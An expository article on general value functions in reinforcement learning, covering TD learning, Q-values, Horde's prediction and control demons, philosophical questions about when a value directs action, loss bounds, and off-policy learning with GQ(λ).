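# General value functions: predicting signals other than reward, and what makes a value direct action

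## Values, predictions and instructions: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical reward. Most such systems contain a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. A general value function uses the same mathematics to predict a signal other than reward, such as the light falling on a robot's sensor or the heat in its motors. Researchers have proposed that a machine could represent knowledge about its world as a large collection of these predictions, which it can learn and check from its own experience.

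A prediction of motor heat seems to be only a claim about the future, while a value in an ordinary reinforcement learning agent seems to be more than that, because the agent goes wherever the value is highest. Both use the same equations, so it is not obvious where the difference comes from or how fundamental it is.

### States, actions and reward

An agent is whatever learns and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with but cannot change at will. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward (a single number, possibly negative) along with a new state. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

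Suppose a warehouse robot is running low on charge and stands at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches the charging dock on its second move. If it turns right, it goes the long way round and arrives on its fourth. The designer has set the reward at 10 for arriving and 0 for every other move. The robot's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

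G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, turning left gives a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and turning right gives 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The short route is better only because of discounting. At γ = 1 both routes return 10, and at γ = 0, where only the next reward counts, both return 0.

The state value V(s) is the average return an agent gets from state s onward if it follows a given policy. It depends on the policy, so the junction is worth 9 to a robot that always turns left, 7.29 to one that always turns right, and about 8.15 to one that tosses a fair coin there. Value also differs from reward. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee.

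Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a state value does not by itself yield a policy. A robot that knows only that the junction's value is 8.15 cannot choose a turn. It would also need a model of where each turn leads, so that it could compare the values of those places. The usual remedy is the action value, or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. If Q(junction, left) = 9 and Q(junction, right) = 7.29, the robot can compare the two and turn left. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value is called greedy. Most learning agents also take some random actions, because an agent that never tries the apparently worse action cannot find out that its estimate was wrong.

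### The temporal-difference error

The robot has to get these estimates from somewhere. It could wait until it reaches the dock, add up what it received, and correct every estimate it made on the way. Temporal-difference (TD) learning starts earlier. Haas explains it with a weather example from a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday the forecaster gives 60%. One could wait for Saturday and compare Monday's forecast with the actual weather. A TD learner lowers Monday's figure on Tuesday, on the strength of the newer forecast. (Monday's forecast has already gone out, of course. What changes is the estimate for the next time conditions look as they did that Monday.)

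When rewards arrive along the way, the comparison has to include them. The TD error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the old state, s′ the new one and r the reward received in between. V(s) is the old prediction. The other two terms make up a new prediction of the same return, one step later and with one actual reward in hand. So the error is the gap between two successive predictions.

Suppose a robot always turns left, and partway through training its estimates are 6 for the junction and 8 for the corridor just past it. It turns left and receives nothing, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2. The robot multiplies this error by a step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to the old estimate, which raises the junction's estimate from 6 to 6.12. On the next move the robot reaches the dock and receives 10. Nothing follows the dock, so the error is 10 − 8 = 2 and the corridor's estimate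 rises to 8.2. On the next trip, this higher corridor estimate will raise the junction's estimate a little further. Over many trips the two estimates approach their true values, 9 and 10.

This arithmetic does not select actions, so the robot would have learned the same numbers if somebody had pushed it along the corridor.

### Prediction and control

Researchers call the task of estimating the values of a given policy prediction, and the task of finding a good policy control. Textbook agents normally do both with the same numbers. The agent estimates Q-values for its current way of acting, shifts its behaviour towards the actions that score highest, estimates again, and so on. Q-learning, probably the best-known method of this kind, folds the improvement into the update itself. Its TD error is

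δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The number therefore estimates what will follow if the agent takes action a now and the best available action ever after. When the time comes to move, the agent looks at the same numbers and (random moves aside) takes the action with the highest one.

The two jobs can be separated even here. Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, and Murphy lists human demonstrations as a possible source. A program could learn good Q-values for greedy driving from a month of recordings of a person driving the warehouse robot, without ever controlling the robot itself, provided the person had tried every turn often enough.

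A standard teaching example has a milder version of the same split. An agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start, and one time in ten the agent moves at random. Q-learning learns the right values for an agent that never moves at random, whose best path is the shortest one, along the cliff's edge. But the agent that acts on those values does make random moves, so it keeps falling off. During learning, it collects less reward than an agent whose estimates allow for the random moves and which takes a longer, safer path.

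Many current systems use actor–critic methods, in which a learned actor selects actions and a learned critic estimates values. During training, actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely. The critic's values therefore shape the behaviour, but the system never chooses an action by looking up which one has the highest value. After training, an engineer can usually delete the critic without changing how the system acts.

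### Shopping lists and inventories

Philosophers' stock example of the difference between stating and instructing is a grocery list. The example goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957, and Millikan (1995) opens *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* with it. The same list can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is already in the bag. If the list includes eggs but the bag has none, the shopper should correct the bag by going back for eggs if it is a shopping list, or correct the list by crossing them out if it is an inventory. A representation is directive if the world ought to match it, as with the shopping list, and descriptive if it ought to match the world, as with the inventory.

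Millikan proposes that some representations both describe how things are and direct what to do. She calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. They are more primitive than a belief combined with a desire, because they lead to action without any inference.

Her first case is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to where the hen is to eat, and it works properly only if there is food there. The same sound carries both a description (food here) and a direction (come and eat), which have different contents.

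A Q-value seems like a good candidate for this category. When the robot's estimate disagrees with its experience, the TD update corrects the estimate, just as one corrects an inventory. Q-values can contain a lot of information about the environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes a method that extracts accurate models of an environment's dynamics from the Q-values of agents trained on a variety of goals. The robot's Q-values also determine which way it turns.

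The comparison with a shopping list is looser. "Eggs" on a shopping list is an instruction to buy eggs, but a Q-value of 9 is not an instruction to obtain exactly 9, and the robot has not misbehaved if it earns 12. If the Q-value is an instruction at all, it is an instruction to turn left, and only because the Q-value for turning right is lower. In a state with a single available action, there is no choice for a Q-value to guide. This doesn't rule out a pushmi-pullyu reading, since the descriptive and directive contents of the hen's call also differ, but the instruction has to come from a comparison between Q-values.

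### Which feature makes a value directive?

A Q-value seems to do both jobs, then, and the question is which of its features makes it directive. An ordinary Q-learning agent offers several candidates:

- The number predicts reward, and reward is the signal that defines the agent's task.
- It belongs to an action, so a set of such numbers ranks the options. State values don't do this without a model.
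- The quantity it estimates already has a maximum over actions inside it, so it concerns a policy of choosing well.
- Some other part of the system reads the number and acts on the highest one.
- The number has a history. A designer, or a training process, put it there to guide behaviour (philosophers disagree about how far use and history fix what a representation means).

Intuitions about simple cases don't settle whether a value's direction comes from the signal or from the chooser. Suppose a driver learns by TD to predict the minutes left until home, with elapsed time as the signal. A greedy chooser that used those predictions as its Q-values would always take the slowest road. To get home quickly, somebody has to negate the signal or tell the chooser to pick the smallest value. This example fits both the view that the direction comes from the chooser and the view that it came in earlier,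 when somebody decided that fewer minutes are better.

The ordinary agent has all these features together, so studying it more closely is unlikely to show which of them makes a value direct action. General value functions help because they let an experimenter change one feature and keep the rest. For instance, the experimenter can predict light instead of reward, or keep the reward and the maximum but not use the result to choose actions.

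### Looking for goals inside a trained system

The question of what makes a value direct action matters in practice to people trying to work out a trained neural network's goals. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that knowing which concepts are active inside a system is not enough. A system that represents a war might believe that the war has broken out, or it might have the war as a goal, and the difference is enormous for safety. He calls the two attitudes belief and desire, or, in terms that assume less, models and goals.

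Behaviour alone often doesn't show what a system's goals are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with bad goals may behave well while that suits it. In their experiments, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through text-based mazes to a goal square. One set of mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Some of those moves would have gone that way by chance. The rest would look the same whether the key had become a minor goal or the model had wrongly estimated that keys help it reach the goal square.

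The same problem arises when researchers look inside a model. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether the model would go on to answer a problem correctly. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and the researchers named these value neurons. The probe estimates a state value as defined above, which is the expected reward from this point on, given how the model itself would continue. The name "value" fits two different roles that this quantity might have in the model. It might be only a prediction, like a student's sense of how an exam is going, or the rest of the network might steer towards whatever raises it, which would make it much closer to a goal.

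If changing a number changes what an agent does, that does not by itself show that the number works like a desire rather than a belief. If an engineer raises the warehouse robot's estimate for turning right to 12, the robot turns right. But convincing a person that the umbrella is in the hall closet also changes where the person walks, and that doesn't make the belief about the umbrella a desire.

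## What a general value function is, and what its mathematics leaves open

An ordinary action value depends on a state, an action, a policy, a reward signal and a discount factor. A designer normally fixes the last three once for the whole agent. A general value function (GVF) has the same form, but the designer chooses these three separately for each prediction, regardless of the agent's overall task.

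### The definition

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, set out the definition as part of a robot architecture, also called Horde, that learns many such predictions at once. Four choices fix what a GVF is about. The paper's name for them is question functions:

- The target policy π is the way of acting that the prediction is about. The robot doesn't have to be acting that way.
- The termination function γ(s) gives a number between 0 and 1 for each state. On arrival in state s, the sum stops with probability 1 − γ(s).
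- The cumulant c(s) is the signal that the GVF adds up, one reading per arrival. (The 2011 paper writes r and calls it a pseudo-reward. "Cumulant" is a later name.)
- The terminal value z(s) is a number added once, at the end, if the sum stops in state s.

If the robot passes through states S₁, S₂ and so on after its first action, and the sum stops at step T, the return is

G = c(S₁) + c(S₂) + … + c(S_T) + z(S_T)

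and the GVF is the average of that return:

q(s, a; π, γ, c, z) = E[G | start in s, take action a, then follow π until the sum stops]

An ordinary value function is the case where the cumulant is the agent's reward and the other functions also match its task.

GVFs can express amounts, durations and probabilities. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a game in which a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. A player might also want to predict how many more moves the game will last. The cumulant is then 1 on every move, the terminal value is 0, and the sum stops when the game ends. If the cumulant is instead 0 and the terminal value is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the GVF gives the probability of winning.

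Like ordinary values, GVFs obey a Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values available one step later:

q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ c(s′) + (1 − γ(s′)) z(s′) + γ(s′) Σ π(a′ | s′) q(s′, a′) ]

The outer sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities, and the inner sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket has one term for the signal on arrival, one for the case where the signal stops accumulating, and one for the case where it continues. Suppose the game ends after the present move half the time and otherwise lasts two more moves. The average number of moves left, counting this one, is then 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 2.

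Later definitions are often shorter. *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (White, 2015), a doctoral thesis from the same group, uses only three question functions. It omits the terminal value z without losing generality, because adding (1 − γ(s))z(s) to the cumulant c(s) has the same effect. Murphy also makes γ a constant, which is less general because the discount can no longer depend on the state.

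### Discounting as a chance of stopping

To see what it loses, it helps to start with the constant case. Suppose γ(s) is 0.9 in every state and the terminal value is 0. The first reading always counts. The second counts only if the sum didn't stop at the first arrival, which has probability 0.9, and the third only if it has survived two arrivals, which has probability 0.81. The average total is therefore

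c₁ + 0.9c₂ + 0.81c₃ + …

This is the ordinary discounted return. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the same average return as a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step.

The sum stops after an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a discount factor γ of 0.9 corresponds to ten steps and 0.95 to twenty. White compares this to waiting for a three on a fair die, which takes six rolls on average.

If γ can vary from state to state, the point where the sum stops can depend on events. White imagines predictions made in a moving car, where the sum stops at the halfway point of the route, when it begins to rain, or when the fuel drops below some level. The car keeps driving after the sum stops. In a similar example from Sutton and colleagues, a racer's spouse cares about when the racer gets home for dinner rather than when the race ends.

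The other question functions can be chosen just as freely. One of White's cumulants is the temperature outside the car, which may be worth knowing but has no obvious connection to driving somewhere quickly. One of the target policies is shaving while the car is moving, and the prediction is whether this is likely to hurt in the next couple of minutes. A driver can estimate that well without ever picking up a razor. The example bears on what makes a value direct action because it shows that a number attached to an action can be knowledge of what would happen if the action were taken, without being used to choose it.

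### A standard of truth

Sutton and colleagues wanted a way to represent knowledge that a robot could learn and check without human help. Their main philosophical claim is that value functions have a clear notion of truth. The four question functions and the way the world works together determine one correct number for each state and action, and an estimate is more accurate the closer it is to that number. The question functions refer only to sensor readings and actions, so nobody has to decide what "bright" or "near" means, as they would for a statement in a hand-written database.

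They suggest measuring accuracy by the average squared error over some distribution of states and actions, though they acknowledge that one can rarely compute this error exactly in practice. The score also depends on which situations get the most weight. An estimator that is excellent in the middle of a room but useless near the walls can still score well if the middle gets most of the weight. And since the correct prediction is an average, a single outcome doesn't refute it. If a robot will collect a total of either 10 or 2 with equal probability, the correct prediction is 6, even though the robot will never observe that total.

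Still, the standard fits the inventory side of the shopping-list comparison, and it has no term for what anybody does with the estimate.

### Prediction demons and control demons

In Horde, each GVF has its own learner, which Sutton and colleagues call a demon. A prediction demon has a given target policy, such as "always drive forward". A control demon's target policy is greedy with respect to its own estimates, so the policy being evaluated changes as the estimates change. The Bellman equation for a control demon takes a maximum over next actions instead of an average.

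Sutton and colleagues write that control demons can learn and represent how to achieve goals, while the knowledge in prediction demons is better thought of as "declarative facts". This distinction concerns what each demon predicts, so it doesn't settle which values are directive. A control demon for light estimates how much light would follow if the robot took a certain action and then kept choosing whatever brings the most light. That estimate is also a claim about what would happen, and the same standard of truth applies to it. The robot doesn't have to be seeking light during training. Sutton and colleagues trained control demons while their robot moved at random.

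A prediction demon can also use the target policy of a control demon. For instance, it can predict whether the light reading will be high once the robot has followed a wall as far as it can. Such a prediction is a declarative fact about goal-directed behaviour.

Accuracy implies more for a control demon than for a prediction demon, though. A prediction demon can be exactly right about a policy that collects very little of the cumulant. But if a control demon's estimates are exactly right for its own greedy policy, in every state and for every action, then no policy collects more of the cumulant, at least with ordinary discounting. If the cumulant is light, an accurate control demon therefore specifies how to collect the most light, but the robot isn't necessarily following that policy.

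### Where the idea came from

White traces the view of knowledge as prediction to the early 1970s. One of the more ambitious early attempts to apply it was a 1991 program by Drescher that simulated two objects and an infant with an eye and a movable hand. The program learned, among other things, what to expect when the hand closed around an object. Drescher reported a single run, in which the program ran out of memory after a couple of hours.

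The more direct line to GVFs starts with *TD Models* (Sutton, 1995), which showed that temporal-difference learning can predict future states as well as rewards, and so can learn a model of how the world behaves. Sutton addressed only prediction, not control.

An agent often can't observe everything about its situation, and the usual remedy was a model with hidden states. Littman and Sutton (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed instead describing the situation by a list of predictions, each about what the agent would observe after certain actions. They proved that such a list never needs more entries than the smallest hidden-state model has states. Modayil and Abbas (2023), in *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data*, cite this result as part of the motivation for an algorithm that forms its own GVF questions.

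Temporal-difference networks came next, and in them one prediction can be about the later value of another. Sutton and two co-authors (2006) describe these networks as having two separate sets of links, a question network that fixes what each prediction is about and an answer network that computes the predictions. The question functions of a GVF keep this separation. White credits a 2010 paper by Maei and Sutton with introducing GVFs. A year later, the Horde paper proposed them as a general format for knowledge.

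Predictions in this tradition had uses, such as keeping track of the agent's situation, but one can define and check a prediction before deciding how to use it.

### One table, four behaviours

A small example shows how much this leaves open. A robot stands at a junction. Action L leads to a room where its light sensor reads 1 for ever, and action R leads to a room where it reads 0.2 for ever. The cumulant is the sensor reading, the discount factor is 0.9 and the terminal value is 0. The values are

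q(L) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

q(R) = 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2

Nothing the robot does later affects the light, so these values are correct for every target policy. A prediction demon and a control demon would learn identical tables.

We can attach four different programs to the table, one at a time. In philosophy, a consumer is the part of a system that reads a representation and does something because of it, though the first program barely fits this definition.

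1. A logging program writes the two numbers to a disk. Some other program drives the wheels, and the robot goes wherever it would have gone anyway.
2. A greedy program picks the action with the highest number. The robot turns left, into the light.
3. The robot is carrying undeveloped film, and its program picks the action with the lowest number. It turns right, into the dim room.
4. Some other program picks the action, and a reflex lowers a shutter over the robot's camera if the number for that action is above 5. The shutter drops when the robot turns left and stays up when it turns right.

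The numbers, the question functions, the world and the table's accuracy are the same in all four cases, so none of them can determine how the robot behaves. The direction may come from the designers, since the second robot's designer wanted light and the third's wanted darkness. The example doesn't settle this. But even if it does, the designers' wishes affected the robots' behaviour through the choice of program, since the designers didn't change the table.

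The example is a little too simple because no later choice matters. Suppose the robot starts one step earlier, in a hallway. It can turn into a side room, where the sensor reads 0.5 forever, or go forward to the junction, where the reading on arrival is 0. The side room is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The value of going forward depends on what the target policy does at the junction. If the policy tosses a coin there, the value is 0.9 × (10 + 2)/2 = 5.4. For a control demon, whose target policy turns left, it is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

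If the robot with the film uses the control demon's numbers, it will choose the side room, since 5 is less than 9. This is a mistake, because it would have received only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by going forward and then turning right. The 9 is correct for a robot that will seek light at the junction, which this robot will not do.

A value computed with a maximum suits a consumer that will go on maximising, but it can mislead one that will do something else. This gives a designer a reason to pair control demons with greedy programs. The pairing is still a separate step, and such a value can also be logged without being used to choose actions.

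### Accurate values and good choices

So far the table has been exactly right. With imperfect estimates, there are two ways to judge it, and they can disagree.

Suppose the robot at the junction has learned estimates of 3 for L and 1 for R, when the true values are 10 and 2. These estimates describe the light poorly, putting the amount on the left at less than a third of its true value. But a greedy program still correctly turns left.

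Now suppose the rooms change so that the true values are 5.1 for L and 4.9 for R, while the estimates are 4.9 for L and 5.1 for R. Each estimate is off by only 0.2, but the greedy program wrongly turns right, and the robot gets 4.9 instead of 5.1. These estimates are much more accurate than the earlier ones but lead to a worse choice, although the robot loses only 0.2.

*Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (2016) makes a similar point about agents that plan with a learned model. It criticises earlier work for bounding the error in the values, and gives a counterexample to show that this is the wrong quantity for judging the resulting policy.

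Judging accuracy requires only the question functions and the world, but judging a choice also requires knowing which end of the scale is good. If the true values are 10 for turning left and 2 for turning right, turning left is perfect for the robot that wants light, but it gives the robot with the film 8 more units of unwanted exposure than turning right would. The reflex depends only on which side of 5 an estimate falls, so estimates of 3 and 1 disable the shutter completely, though they are harmless to the greedy program.

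The greedy program responds only to the order of the values within a state. Somebody could therefore make any of these changes to a finished table without affecting its choices:

- add the same amount to every action's value in a state (even a different amount in each state);
- multiply all the values by the same positive number;
- stretch or squeeze them in any other way that keeps their order.

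Multiplying by −1 reverses the order, and turns the greedy program into the film robot's program. The other consumers tolerate different changes:

| Consumer | Values 10 and 2 | Values 3 and 1 | Values 110 and 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | No effect on behaviour | No effect on behaviour | No effect on behaviour |
| Highest value | Turns left | Turns left | Turns left |
| Lowest value | Turns right | Turns right | Turns right |
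| Shutter above 5 | Drops on L only | Never drops | Drops on L and R |

One table can thus give several behaviours. Different tables can also give the same behaviour, so somebody who watches the greedy robot turn left can infer that the number for L is higher, but not whether the two numbers are 10 and 2 or 110 and 102.

This freedom applies when choosing from a finished table, but not during learning. If every value in the example were 100 too high, the temporal-difference error in the bright room would be 1 + 0.9 × 110 − 110 = −10, and learning would lower the estimates. The update moves the values toward accurate predictions even when whatever uses them needs only their order.

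One can't safely make the same changes to the cumulant either. Adding a constant to every reading raises all the values equally if the sum has the same chance of stopping everywhere, but it can change which action has the highest value if some actions end the sum sooner. For the warehouse robot, the two-move route on the left was worth 9 and the four-move route on the right 7.29. If the reward for every move goes up by 2, so that arriving earns 12 instead of 10, left is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 and right is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 0.729 × 12 ≈ 14.17. A greedy robot now takes the longer route because it receives the extra reward on more moves.

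### How much can a wrong value cost?

Accuracy and good choice are different standards, but they aren't independent. If no estimate is off by more than ε, a greedy program can prefer a worse action only when the true values of the two actions are within 2ε of each other, because one estimate can be at most ε too high and the other at most ε too low. With true values of 10 and 2, the estimates can each be off by anything less than 4 and the robot will still turn left. (Errors of 7 and 1 also happened to be harmless, because both estimates were too low.)

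A robot that makes such a mistake at every step can lose 2ε now, 2ε discounted by γ at the next step, and so on. The total is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

Singh and Yee proved this bound for action values in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). Their version for state values, 2γε/(1 − γ), applies when the agent has an exact model for looking one step ahead. In both versions, ε is the largest error relative to the values of the best possible policy. The bound therefore suits a control demon, or an ordinary Q-learning agent, better than a prediction demon with an arbitrary target policy.

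The bound is very loose. In the example with errors of 0.2, it allows a loss of 0.4/0.1 = 4, but the actual loss was 0.2. For the estimates of 3 and 1, the largest error is 7 and the bound is 140, although no choice could have lost the robot more than 8 and it lost nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the state-value version "pessimistic but finite", and notes that a 1% error in the values could mean a 198% error in the value of the policy (the figure for a discount factor of 0.99). The bound is still reassuring because it is finite. Before results of this kind, it wasn't obvious that small errors in the values could cause only a limited loss.

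More recent work gets tighter results by using the gap between the best action and the alternatives. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) shows that value errors do much less damage in problems where near-ties between actions are rare. The error enters its bound raised to a power greater than 1, which shrinks small errors further. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) bounds how far the greedy action can be from the best one. This bound depends on the size of the estimation error relative to how steeply the value falls away from the best action. A rough estimate is good enough when the value falls steeply. Mistakes are more likely when it falls gradually, but they also tend to lose little value.

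Singh and Yee warn against reading too much into a small loss of discounted reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal 20 moves away, with a discount factor of 0.5. The value of heading there is 10 × 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.00002. A robot that never arrives loses only that much value, but it fails completely at the task its designer had in mind.

Singh and Yee's guarantee requires that the approximation be good, that the discount factor not be too close to 1, and that the agent actually follow a greedy policy. The last condition always roughly holds for an ordinary agent, but it often fails for a GVF. The bound therefore doesn't limit how badly the logging robot behaves, however accurate its table is.

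### The policy-improvement theorem

The strongest mathematical link between values and action is the policy-improvement theorem. For any policy π, if a new policy always takes the action whose exact value under π is highest, its expected return from every state is at least as high as π's.

The proof switches from the old policy to the greedy one a step at a time. Suppose the agent makes one greedy move and then goes back to the old policy. This can't be worse than following the old policy throughout, since the greedy move is by definition the one with the highest value when the old policy follows. The same reasoning applies in the next state, so making a second greedy move before going back can't make things worse either. Extending this indefinitely gives the greedy policy itself, and no added move lowers the expected return. Murphy writes the same argument in matrix form. Sutton and colleagues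 note that if the two policies are equally good in every state, both are optimal. A control demon whose predictions are exactly right for its own greedy policy must therefore have found an optimal policy.

In the hallway example, a policy that chooses by coin toss at both points has values of 5.4 for going forward, 5 for the side room, 10 for L and 2 for R. Its average return is therefore 5.2 from the hallway and 6 from the junction. The greedy policy goes forward and turns left, for a return of 9 from the hallway and 10 from the junction.

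The estimate of 5.4 for going forward was correct for a robot that tosses a coin at the junction. A robot that acts greedily on that estimate no longer tosses the coin, and it gets 9. If its designer wants estimates for the new behaviour, the agent has to learn them again. Policy iteration is the repeated cycle of estimating values and then acting greedily on them.

The theorem proves that acting on values improves a policy, but "improves" here means only "collects more of the cumulant", so the proof does not show that values are inherently for guiding action. The theorem holds just as well for a GVF that predicts motor heat, where the improved policy runs the motors hotter. Reversing every inequality in the proof shows that always taking the lowest-valued action collects no more of the cumulant than the old policy did, which is the version that the designer of the film robot needs.

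Both versions describe what follows if a program applies a certain rule to the values. Whether any program does so is a separate fact about the system. The theorem gives designers an excellent reason to connect a greedy program to a value function, and may well explain why so many of them have, but it can't establish that a particular set of values is connected to such a program.

Sutton and colleagues call this gap an important limitation, writing that they have made "only suggestive comments" about how an agent could use knowledge in the form of GVFs. They also defend leaving it open as a sensible way to divide the problem, since learning the predictions was hard enough and methods for choosing actions from values already existed.

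## How many predictions are learned from one stream of experience

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but Horde's demons make predictions about many. One demon may predict the light if the robot always drives forward, while another predicts the motor heat if it spins in place. The robot could follow each policy in turn, with each demon learning only while the robot follows its policy. With a thousand policies, each demon would learn from a thousandth of the robot's experience.

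The alternative is off-policy learning, in which a demon learns about its target policy from data that another policy, the behaviour policy, produced. Q-learning already does this for one target policy, the greedy one. Sutton and colleagues wanted it for every demon at once, because the robot's actions match a given target policy only occasionally, and rarely for more than a few steps in a row. Suppose a robot picks at random from five actions, one of which drives it forward. The chance that its next ten actions all drive it forward is about one in ten million, so a demon that needed complete runs would learn almost nothing. But a fifth of its steps are forward steps, and TD learning can use each one because it substitutes the next estimate for the rest of the run, which is called bootstrapping.

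### Correcting for the difference between policies

The behaviour policy takes actions in different proportions from the target policy. The usual correction is the importance ratio

ρ = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where π is the target policy and b the behaviour policy. If the target policy always drives forward and the robot actually does so half the time, ρ is 2 for driving forward and 0 for anything else. Suppose the light reads 10 after driving forward and 4 after turning. The plain average of the robot's readings is 7, but the weighted average is ½ × 2 × 10 + ½ × 0 × 4 = 10, which is correct for a robot that always drives forward. The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take, since no weighting can make up for data that doesn't exist.

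The ratios multiply over several steps. A run of four forward steps happens once in 16 attempts and gets a weight of 16, while the other 15 attempts get a weight of 0. The estimate is still right on average, but it can be far off when it is based on only a few attempts.

Most of these algorithms also use eligibility traces. When the warehouse robot reached its dock, the TD error corrected the corridor's estimate at once, but the junction's estimate did not change until the next trip. An eligibility trace, a fading record of where the robot has recently been, lets each error also correct the estimates for those earlier places, with smaller corrections for places further back. The trace shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step, where λ is a trace rate between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the dock's error of 2 would also raise the junction's estimate on the same trip, by 0.1 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09,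 from 6.12 to 6.21. At λ = 0 the error corrects only the latest place, and at λ = 1 the algorithm effectively stops bootstrapping.

Off-policy algorithms also multiply the trace by the importance ratio. If the robot takes an action the target policy never would, the ratio is 0, so the trace becomes 0 too. What happens next then doesn't change the predictions for earlier states, because it isn't evidence of what would have followed from them under the target policy.

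### How the estimates can diverge

A robot with dozens of sensors almost never gets exactly the same readings twice, so a table with one entry per situation would stay mostly empty. Horde instead uses a form of function approximation, describing each situation and action by a list of numbers called features, written φ. Each demon has one weight per feature, written θ, and its estimate is the sum of each feature times its weight. The features come from tile coding, which lays several offset grids over the sensor readings. Each feature corresponds to one grid cell, and is 1 if the current reading falls in that cell and 0 otherwise. Similar readings share cells, so learning about one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones.

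Ordinary TD learning can fail when it combines function approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy data. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give a minimal example with two states. From either state, going left leads to the first and going right leads to the second. The cumulant is always 0, so every correct value is 0. The only feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so a single weight θ gives estimates of θ and 2θ. The target policy always goes right, but the robot goes each way half the time, so ρ is 2 for right and 0 for left.

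Suppose θ starts at 10, the step size is 0.1 and γ is 0.9.

- When the robot goes right from the first state, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and θ changes by 2 × 0.1 × 8 × 1 = +1.6.
- When it goes right from the second state, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, and θ changes by 2 × 0.1 × (−2) × 2 = −0.8.

These moves are equally common, so θ tends to rise, although the correct answer is 0. A larger θ then makes the next rise larger. Counting left moves, which change nothing, θ grows by an average of 2% per step. At that rate, θ would be about 72 after 100 steps and 4 billion after 1,000. A smaller step size would only slow this growth.

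If the robot followed the target policy, it would go right once and then stay in the second state, where every update lowers θ. But its left moves keep taking it back to the first state, where θ rises again. If each state had its own weight, raising the first estimate wouldn't raise the second. Without bootstrapping, the demon would compare its estimates with the actual returns, which are all 0.

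*TD Convergence* (2023) traces the divergence in an example of this kind to the similar features of the two states. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) proves that ordinary TD learning with traces converges on off-policy data if λ is large enough, which makes sense because a large λ means less bootstrapping. Divergence also seems to be rare in practice, even though several prominent systems use algorithms that can diverge (Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues, *Prediction in Intelligence*, 2019). But rare failures matter more when a robot runs thousands of learners unattended.

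### The GQ(λ) updates

Horde learns with GQ(λ), a gradient temporal-difference (TD) method. Ordinary TD learning moves the old estimate towards the new one as if the new one were fixed, although both depend on the same weights. Gradient methods account for this dependence by reducing the mean squared projected Bellman error. To compute this error, one would first use the Bellman equation and the current estimates to calculate what each estimate should be. The features usually can't represent those values exactly, so one would then find the closest set of values they can represent. The error is the average squared difference between that set and the current estimates.

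Suppose the robot takes action A in state S and arrives in S′, and φ is the feature vector for S and A. Each demon then makes five calculations. A dot between two vectors means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

1. φ̄ = Σ π(a | S′) φ(S′, a). This averages the features of the possible next actions, using the target policy's probabilities. The robot's own next action doesn't matter here.
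2. δ = c(S′) + (1 − γ(S′)) z(S′) + γ(S′) θ·φ̄ − θ·φ. This is the TD error for a general value function.
3. e ← φ + γ(S) λ(S) ρ e. This fades the old trace and adds the current features, with ρ = π(A | S) / b(A | S).
4. θ ← θ + α [δe − γ(S′)(1 − λ(S′))(w·e) φ̄]. This changes the weights that produce the prediction.
5. w ← w + α_w [δe − (w·φ) φ]. This changes a second set of weights, which has its own step size.

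In line 4, δe is the ordinary TD update, and the rest is a correction that uses the second weight vector, w. Line 5 trains w to predict the TD error from the features, so w·φ approximates the expected error in the current situation. If that error is positive, ordinary TD learning will keep raising the current estimate, and shared features may raise the next estimate too. The correction then lowers the weights that produce the next estimate.

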